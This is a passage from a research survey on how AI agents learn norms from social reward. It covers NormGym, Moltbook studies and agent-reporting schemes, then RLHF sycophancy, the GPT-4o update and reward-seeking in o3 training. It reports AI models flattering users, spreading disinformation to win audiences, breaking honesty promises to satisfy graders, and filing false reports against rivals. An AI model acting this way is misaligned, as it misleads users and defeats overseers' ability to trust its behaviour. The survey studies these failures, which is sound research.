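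Woodgate and Ajmeri tested this in a simulated berry harvest. Each agent can gather only one colour, some colours are more plentiful than others, and agents can throw berries to each other. An episode ends after 200 steps or when all the agents have died. The researchers trained separate societies on each principle for 1,000 episodes:

| Society | Inequality (Gini index) | Berries of the worst-off agent | Total berries | Steps per episode |
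|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The PriENE society had the least inequality and the longest episodes, and came second on the other two measures. Its inequality was only 0.01 lower than the egalitarian society's. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe the results as preliminary and report no margins of error, so the order could easily change in a larger experiment.

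Results from the societies with a single principle suggest that rewarding an agent each time it moves things in the direction a principle favours doesn't guarantee the outcome the principle aims for. The utilitarian society didn't produce the most berries, and the worst-off member fared much worse in the maximin society than in the egalitarian one.

### What is left to learn from others

In PriENE, the agent calculates its signals from a formula, and no other agent approves or disapproves. Woodgate and Ajmeri call these signals "self-directed sanctions". They chose this design because an agent that learns from how others behave may perpetuate existing injustices, whereas an agent that follows a principle can improve on current practice. The objection applies to the agents of Vinitsky and colleagues, which could settle on a berry colour that none of them preferred. But designers who avoid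 a community's mistakes this way can introduce their own. Someone had to choose PriENE's principles and give three of them equal weight, and Woodgate and Ajmeri note that one could instead let any single negative signal decide.

Chaput's judges are closer to social reward because they are separate agents that react to what the learner does, but they don't learn from the neighbourhood. If residents began to resent people who charge their batteries at night, the rewards would stay the same until a designer edited a judge. The learners affect each other, since the best time to store energy depends on when everyone else does, but their neighbours' opinions of them don't affect their rewards. Similarly, in Tennant and colleagues' model, the opponent's last move determines whether the learner can incur the deontological penalty, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether the opponent minds what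 the learner does.

Designers can leave some of these decisions to users. *Chapter 7 Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* describes a later version of Chaput's system in which agents receive a separate reward for each value, detect conflicts between values and settle them according to people's preferences. One household could then put inclusiveness first while its neighbour put affordability first. Chaput had already raised the worry that users might set their preferences so that their agent ignored a value altogether. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists transparency and low cost among the strengths of built-in moral rewards, and simplicity and inflexibility among their weaknesses. It proposes combining them with reward models learned from people, so that the reward would again depend partly on human approval.

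## Whether language-model agents pick up unfamiliar norms from others

Someone who joins a group may already know its norms, follow them once someone explains them, or have to work them out from what members do and punish. A language model can be good at one of these and poor at another. A library robot that runs on a language model has probably learned from its training text that it should whisper. If a librarian tells it that visitors leave only by the left-hand door, it can probably follow that rule. The door rule is harder to learn if nobody mentions it and readers only frown at people who use the other door.

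In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much stating a norm can help. They had 96 people play a game in which one player controls a car and the other a pedestrian, and both want to cross a junction first without colliding. Five language models then took over from players at selected moments in the recorded games. Three of the models made a collision more likely than the human players had, but were no more likely to cross first.

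The researchers compared good games with bad ones and found three principles behind the good ones. It becomes clear early who will go first, one player yields when the other claims priority, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first. When the researchers added these principles to the prompt, the same three models were less likely than people to collide and just as likely to cross first. But the researchers had worked out the norms from the recordings, so the models only had to follow them.

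### Learning in context and in weights

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay the same while people use the model. Its context is the material it receives each time it produces an answer, such as instructions, recent events and notes from earlier. An agent may behave better while its context includes a record of a scolding. Unless training has also built the lesson into its weights, the agent is likely to go back to its old behaviour once the record drops out.

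Yang and colleagues first wrote the principles into a prompt, which changed only the model's context. They then trained small, fast networks to reproduce the improved behaviour, which put the norms into those networks' weights. In live games with people, these networks scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people did.

### Fifty invented norms

NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether a model can learn a norm it couldn't have known in advance. A newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents and has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The café has one hidden norm. An agent that breaks it loses 20 points, as much as the newcomer earns for its whole errand, and is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see.

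The 50 norms fall into four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt colour has its own seating area |

Li and colleagues used arbitrary norms, like the silly rules about harmless berries, so that models couldn't rely on information about cafés from their training data.

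The model, as the newcomer, has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, it receives a picture of the café and a description of where everyone is, chooses a move, and writes down what it believes the norm is. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the model can observe violations. Its last stated belief then stays fixed, and it gets six new errands, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a pharmacy. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the model can't comply by luck. An errand counts as a joint success only if the model completes it without violating the norm.

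These are the rates of joint success, in per cent. The first five columns are for the café:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
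| Best human performance | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Best reinforcement learner | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures happened because it hadn't worked out the norm. Four smaller open models succeeded at most 4% of the time. The strongest models mostly carried over what they learned to a new place.

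The table gives the best human result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm. Li and colleagues wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, and these results don't show how well a typical person would do.

The language models in the table learned only in context, while the reinforcement learners learned in their weights from scratch, with a separate learner for each norm and a million steps of practice. Without penalties, the reinforcement learners completed nearly every errand in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they seem to have learned that moving is dangerous without learning which moves are forbidden. They completed few errands, spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the test episodes.

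### Learning mostly from their own mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. The human participants, by contrast, mostly reported learning from watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own mistakes.

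In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a cross. The model kept its belief until step 96, when it received a cross for one of its own moves. The simulation punishes every violation immediately, so an observer who knew this could have rejected the belief after a single unpunished move. The model's memory covered only the last ten steps, but ten steps would have contained about thirty counterexamples on average.

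The prompts may account for some of this asymmetry. They described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, whereas other agents' red crosses appeared only in the picture. That can't fully explain the 173 moves, since the prompts listed where everyone was. Li and colleagues also measured beliefs by having GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, rate how well each belief matched the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its ratings, but they had seen the model's score and reasons before giving their own.

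The models also inferred norms that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and another 29% restated the task. In one café where the queue had to bend left, the model described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. The Bayesian learner in the orchard had the same tendency. NormGym penalizes a spurious rule only if it stops the agent from finishing its errand, so the success rates partly hide the problem.

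### Copying habits along with norms

A model could also score well by copying whatever the other agents do. To check for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors. In one of those two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way.

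*Reading the Room* found much more copying in a different setting. A newcomer joins a group of language models that discuss exam questions and follow a hidden writing norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it ran on a leading model. It did better with an added component that infers the norm, or at least imitates the others' style, and edits the newcomer's answers to fit.

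The researchers then gave individual members harmless quirks that had no effect on whether the others would talk to them. Newcomers that followed the norm better also copied more of the quirks. Next, the researchers capped answers at 200 words and introduced quirks that took up a lot of space, such as starting with a sonnet. The newcomers kept copying, unlike young children, who copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. With the strongest model, the newcomers' accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

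The type of sanction may partly explain the difference between the two studies. A red cross appears right after the offending move, while silence follows a whole answer and could be a response to anything in it. *Reading the Room* also used different models, and the check in NormGym covered only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already learned perfectly.

### Training the skill

None of the language models discussed so far had been trained to learn norms. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small model, with four billion parameters, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. They wanted to improve its ability to learn a new norm in context, so memorising the training norms wouldn't have helped.

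They compared four exercises:

| Exercise | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% |
| Pick the hidden norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a move that complies with it | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks it | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge those of others | 13.7% |

The 13.7% figure represents seven successes out of 51, from three errands for each of 17 norms. The model got better at the exercises. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. But this hardly helped it in the café, and even after training, its beliefs barely changed when it observed other agents' conduct and sanctions.

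The best result also came partly from training before reinforcement learning, when the researchers had the model imitate successful runs by other models. The model that practised only choosing moves had the same earlier training but reached just 2.0%, so the combination of exercises probably mattered.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that NormGym is simpler than real communities. Its norms never change, its sanctions are public and immediate, and its other agents follow a script. In real communities, feedback is often unclear and several norms may apply at once. The training experiment used only a small model, and developers have since released stronger models than those in the main test, so current models can probably exceed 55.3%.

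### Socialisation on Moltbook

NormGym tests agents for a human ability in a community that the researchers scripted. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that tests for human capacities limit what researchers can find, and that building norms into agents reveals nothing about the norms that groups of language models produce by themselves. Researchers could watch such a group on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes.

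*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) defines AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction in an AI-only society. The change must go beyond the agent's own drift and the effects of outside events. This definition covers any influence that agents have on each other, not just approval and disapproval. The data include about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February 2026.

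The researchers represented each post as an embedding and asked three questions about individual agents:

- Did an agent's later posts differ from its earlier ones? The differences were generally modest, and smallest for the most active agents. Agents didn't drift in a shared direction or towards the average post on the site.
- Did agents move towards what the community had approved of?
- Did an agent's posts become more like a post it had commented on? They did so no more than they came to resemble a random post from the same day.

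The question about approval bears most directly on social reward. To answer it, the researchers took ten of an agent's posts in a row and picked the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, counting upvotes minus downvotes. They then checked whether the next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones and further from the unpopular ones. Their measure is

net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts.

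Suppose an agent's posts were on average 0.30 from both groups, and its next ten are 0.34 from the unpopular group and 0.25 from the popular one. Net progress is 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09, so the agent has moved toward the popular group and away from the unpopular one. The researchers also shuffled the scores among the ten posts at random and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and almost exactly matched the shuffled ones. They found the same when they compared wording instead of meaning.

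Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents had "profound inertia" and that a large population and a lot of interaction aren't enough for socialisation. Their results are good evidence that votes didn't change what most agents wrote about during the site's first two weeks. They are weaker evidence about norms, because an agent could learn to stop insulting people or giving away secrets while still writing about much the same topics.

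Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach a different conclusion using a full month of data on 148,000 agents. They compared agents' posts with the agents' descriptions of themselves. In 71% of cases, an agent's posts were less like its description after its most popular post. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a response to social reward. But they didn't shuffle the votes, and agents in their data also drifted away from their descriptions over time. On 9 February, near-identical posts about a digital token made up 96% of the site's posts, which would have moved the averages away from almost any self-description. Also, an agent whose posts become less like its description is not necessarily moving towards what others approve of.

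Feng and colleagues found agents expressing norms. In communities unrelated to digital tokens, about a third of the 886 posts that discussed the flood complained about it. These complaints show that agents can object to conduct, but not that the offenders learned from them.

Some Moltbook participants may not have been agents. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access code could post in an agent's name, and a researcher found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. *Form Without Function* (2026) notes that earlier studies of Moltbook communities hadn't traced agents' behaviour to the platform's instruction files, which could produce shared habits without any social learning.

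Neither Moltbook study changed any weights. An upvote doesn't retrain the model behind an agent, so it can affect the agent only through its context. Zero net progress could therefore mean that agents ignored the votes or that many never received them. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's behaviour on Moltbook depends mostly on a configuration file called SOUL.md, and much less on social feedback. An agent with permission to edit this file can make lasting changes to its instructions without any change to its weights. In some documented cases, agents that did so drifted in personality or became hostile.

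*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found similar inertia in simulations where language-model agents were initially instructed to be altruistic or selfish. The agents tended to stay close to their initial norm, which the study attributes to their learning only in context and not copying successful strategies. But context can still strongly influence agents while it is available to them. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes agents that volunteered personal and family details, and argues that exposure to a community's posts can change an agent's conduct even if the agent never internalises the community's norms. It also cites controlled experiments in which groups of language models readily formed shared conventions, so the inertia on Moltbook may be due more to how people set up those agents than to what the models can do.

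### Agents that report each other

In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when language-model agents can report each other for breaking norms. The agents' prompts state the norms, so nobody has to discover them, but the agents have reasons to break them. The study has three competitive settings:

- marketing agents write social media posts and compete for votes from simulated users;
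- chatbots answer the same request in pairs, and simulated users choose the better answer;
- fishing agents share a lake, where the fish may die out if the agents take too many.

The norms come from real documents, including Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for fisheries. In the simplest version, a single report removes the accused agent, which then earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

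Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of them by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the three settings. They created the good counterparts of these agents by fine-tuning the same model on good advice and secure code. They prompted other bad agents to win at all costs or, in some versions, to misuse the reports. During the simulation, all the agents learned only in context, from their last five rounds, and their weights did not change.

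The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms much more often than the good ones, although their prompts told them not to. In the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports, and some of their written reasoning mentioned getting rid of competitors. As a result, the simplest version removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting their reports were mostly accurate. Honest reporting was in their own interest there, since an agent benefits when rivals that overfish are removed.

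False reports would also mislead a newcomer learning norms from sanctions. In the lawn example, one scolding raised the observer's belief in a rule from 0.26 to 0.90, because bystanders rarely objected when there was no rule. If rivals objected 40% of the time when there was no rule, the same scolding would raise the belief only to about 0.31. NormGym doesn't have this problem because its red crosses are never wrong.

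Ye and Steinhardt tried four sturdier mechanisms:

1. In Checked, a small language model examines each report and removes the accused only if it finds a clear violation.
2. Backfire does the same but also removes anyone whose report turns out to be false.
3. RepVote gives each agent a reputation, which starts at 2/3. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the check takes place only when that score reaches 2/3.
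4. EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f). After one false report and no accurate ones, its reputation is 1/2, so its next report can't trigger a check by itself. But an agent can protect its reputation by mixing accurate reports with false ones. With ten of each, its reputation is still 0.52. EscRepVote replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the size of the penalty. If k is 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.07.

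To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt scored how well removals separated agents that had broken a norm from those that hadn't. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. They tested four kinds of bad agent in each of the three settings, which gives 12 combinations:

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Worst of all 12 |
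|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Backfire did best against agents explicitly prompted to misuse the reports, because those agents soon got themselves removed. But Backfire treats an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying, and it did worse than chance with the fine-tuned chatbots.

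Ye and Steinhardt note that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that a clever adversary might try to fool the model that checks the reports. Their scores measure whether the right agents were removed, not whether sanctions improve anyone's conduct. A removed agent has no further chance to behave better, and the study leaves open whether the remaining agents became more careful after seeing the removal.

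## When training on approval teaches pleasing instead of the norm

An upvote on Moltbook doesn't change an agent's weights, but chatbot companies use people's reactions to a model's answers to change its weights. Their main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is probably the largest use of social reward so far. It makes models more helpful, but it can also teach them to please whoever is judging instead of following the norm the judge meant to uphold.

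### How comparisons become a reward

People are inconsistent when they score answers out of ten, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. The method turns such choices into a reward:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. They train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the choices.
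3. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

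Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible.

The last step then maximises

average score − β × drift,

where the drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model has only seen certain kinds of answers. Without it, the language model might wander into strange text that happens to score well.

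Suppose a visitor asks a library's chatbot, "I took a quick call in the reading room. That was fine, wasn't it?" The library has a norm against calls there, so the correct answer is that they belong in the lobby. A flattering answer is that the call was fine and that keeping it short was considerate. Of 100 raters, the 40 who know the norm choose the correct answer, and the other 60 choose the flattering one. The formula fits these choices best if the flattering answer scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the correct one.

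Before training, the chatbot gives the correct answer 80% of the time and the flattering one 20% of the time. The best policy under the penalty makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β), with these results:

| Penalty β | Probability of the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

With a weak penalty, a 60–40 split among the raters leads the model to give the pleasing answer that the majority preferred almost every time, so the raters who knew the norm have almost no influence. Researchers call this habit sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

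### What the judge can't check

A reward model can wrongly predict what the raters like, as the badly trained caregiver model did when it led its agent to walk in loops. More data helps with such errors, but it doesn't help when the raters themselves like the wrong answer.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. They correctly identify the acceptable answer in 900 pairs, but in the other 100 they pick one that looks acceptable and isn't. A reward model that measured real acceptability would correctly predict 900 of their choices, while one that measured how acceptable an answer looks to these raters would predict all 1,000. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it favours the second model. Collecting another 10,000 comparisons from the same people would widen the gap in correct predictions.

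Both standards predict the same choices on the 900 easy pairs, so only the 100 hard pairs can separate them, and those pairs are evidence for the wrong standard.

This can happen even with good raters. They may share a firm norm against lying and would object if they knew that an answer was false. But the model learns only from their reactions, and people don't react to lies they haven't noticed. The drift penalty doesn't fix this, because it keeps the model closer to where it started, which slows any real improvement as well as the move towards flattery.

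### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

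OpenAI didn't give the weights of its signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 1.5 points lower on the buttons. If the buttons make up 20% of the total, the correct answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If they make up half, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, and the model learns to flatter even though only the weights have changed.

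The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the model had been trained on, through button clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model.

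This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and the company calls its assessment early. Several things changed at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons. So the episode is good evidence that a model can become more sycophantic and still pass ordinary tests, but weaker evidence about how much the buttons contributed.

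OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when flattery has consequences that people notice. If a chatbot approves of phone calls in the library, a reader who gets thrown out for making one will stop being satisfied with that answer. But users who never discover that an answer was wrong may stay satisfied for years.

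### Training to win an audience

An experiment can isolate the effect of approval better than a product update can. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

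For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each chose a message and gave their reasons. In one version, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. Neither version had a separate reward model or a drift penalty, so the procedure is simpler than the one chatbot companies use.

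GPT-4o then compared the models' messages with the source material and flagged various kinds of misconduct. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged:

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices | Qwen, choices and reasons | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices | Llama, choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
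| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Almost everything got worse, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Only Llama's disinformation on social media fell. The audience saw the messages but not the source material, so it could not tell an accurate pitch from an invented one.

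The increases sound larger in the paper's summary, where Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% appears as 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in campaign disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

It is also unclear how much the misconduct helped the models win. When El and Zou trained Qwen on the audience's choices alone, its sales pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half. The model may have learned a bolder style that the audience barely noticed, or fine-tuning a model on its own writing may make it less careful with facts. Training another copy on messages picked at random would help show how much the audience's choices mattered.

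The models' gains in persuasiveness carried over from the simulated audience to real people. When people compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama, they preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

### Siding with the grader

A model can learn to please its judges without representing them at all. If praise and exaggeration tend to earn approval, training makes them more common. A capable model might also work out what its judge wants and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and study it in OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

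In their study, the judge is a grader, the automated process that scores a model's output during training. Its scores are social reward only in a loose sense, since a grader may be just a set of tests for computer code. But the same ambiguity arises, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers intended.

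Højmark and colleagues separated pleasing the grader from following the norm by changing what models believed about the grader. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, which described the grader's preferences as established facts. They did this instead of describing the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test.

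In early trials, the documents described only one authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain programming style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. To avoid this, the researchers made each later set of documents describe two authorities with opposite preferences. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, behaviour has shifted 30 percentage points towards the grader.

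The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority on short programming tasks. They then applied it to successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages tended to side more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little between stages when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other.

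Another test involved honesty. The model had promised to be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so, with about 300 runs for each:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version had also broken its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards honesty accounted for most of the gap. The model looked much more honest after reading them, but apparently because it expected honesty to score well. Someone who saw only the 9% might have concluded that it had learned the norm of keeping promises.

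The results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The run had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that the documents may have favoured one authority in a way they overlooked.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as tests of code.) This course project may have been less sensitive than the original study, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking and that the details of the training matter.

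### Why varied training might make it worse

The variety of training tasks may be one such detail. The blog post *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the learner either reasons about what will earn reward or uses a skill specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and the more successful one becomes more common.

A simplified example shows why variety in tasks matters. Suppose a learner makes 10,000 attempts, using task-specific skills in half of them and working out what the grader wants in the other half, and any skill needs 100 attempts to become reliable. If there are 10 kinds of task, each task-specific skill gets 500 attempts, which is enough, but if there are 1,000 kinds, each gets only 5. If working out what the grader wants is much the same skill everywhere, it gets 5,000 attempts in both cases. With 1,000 kinds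 of task, it is the only skill that becomes reliable, and reinforcement learning will make it more common.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps the learner on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at one approach never helps with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. A reader commented on the post that arithmetic also carries over well but isn't reward-seeking. By the same reasoning, variety could favour a general skill at working out what people really want. Training would then favour the grader's verdict over people's wishes only where the two differ.

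*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers report that the framework held up in tests on several training pipelines. These results support the framework in general but don't establish that more varied training caused the trend in o3.

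If the prediction is right, it undermines a standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson from its examples, which is to add more varied ones. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will also do well on the new examples. It might instead learn more about what graders reward.

### Giving the learner more than a verdict

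A bare preference contains little information, so several groups have tried to give models more detailed feedback. In 2023, Ruibo Liu and colleagues trained language models on records of a simulated society in which models answered questions, received ratings and comments from other models, and revised their answers. The models in training could therefore see what others objected to and what a better answer looked like. SOTOPIA-RL later trained models on role-played social situations such as negotiations. It scores individual remarks on several qualities, including progress towards a goal and effects on the relationship, instead of giving the whole conversation one score.

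Both methods address the problem in the library example, where the robot can't tell from a glare what it did wrong. But they still use other models' opinions as the standard. Although more detailed scores make those opinions easier to learn, a remark that only seems considerate can still score as well as one that is, so the incentive to please remains.

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, changed the source of the reward. A student model works on a maths problem in conversation with a teacher model, which can see the correct answer and comments on the student's attempts. The student earns a reward only if it reaches the correct solution within four turns, so it gains nothing by flattering the teacher. The teacher's comments provide information but no reward, much like the separate, unemotional channel Turing proposed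 for instructions.

The training improved the student model's use of feedback. It solved 69.9% of maths problems revealed piece by piece, compared with 62.7% before training and 63.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. The benefit carried over from maths to programming and from programming to maths. With some earlier practice in asking questions, the model was also more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete.

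Cook and colleagues didn't measure pleasing, and their method might encourage one form of it. The teacher knows the right answer, so the student may learn to accept any correction, including a mistaken one from a user. A teacher who sometimes insisted on a wrong answer would test this. The method also relies on problems with answers a program can check. Cook and colleagues say more subjective tasks would need more nuanced reward models, and for ethics that would probably mean bringing back a judge who can be fooled.

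Another option is to keep the judge but reward traits such as truthfulness. OpenAI did this using reinforcement learning in realistic conversations, and reports that the improvements carried over to other tests and persisted under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. These findings about behaviour are encouraging, but a model that has become good at working out what graders want should also do well on tests of truthfulness, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model has learned to be truthful or to please graders.

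Developers can also supply written reasons. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of just listing principles. A reason can cover cases that no rater has seen. If a chatbot learns that calls are banned from the reading room because they disturb people who are concentrating, it can infer that playing a video aloud is wrong too, even if every rater overlooks it.

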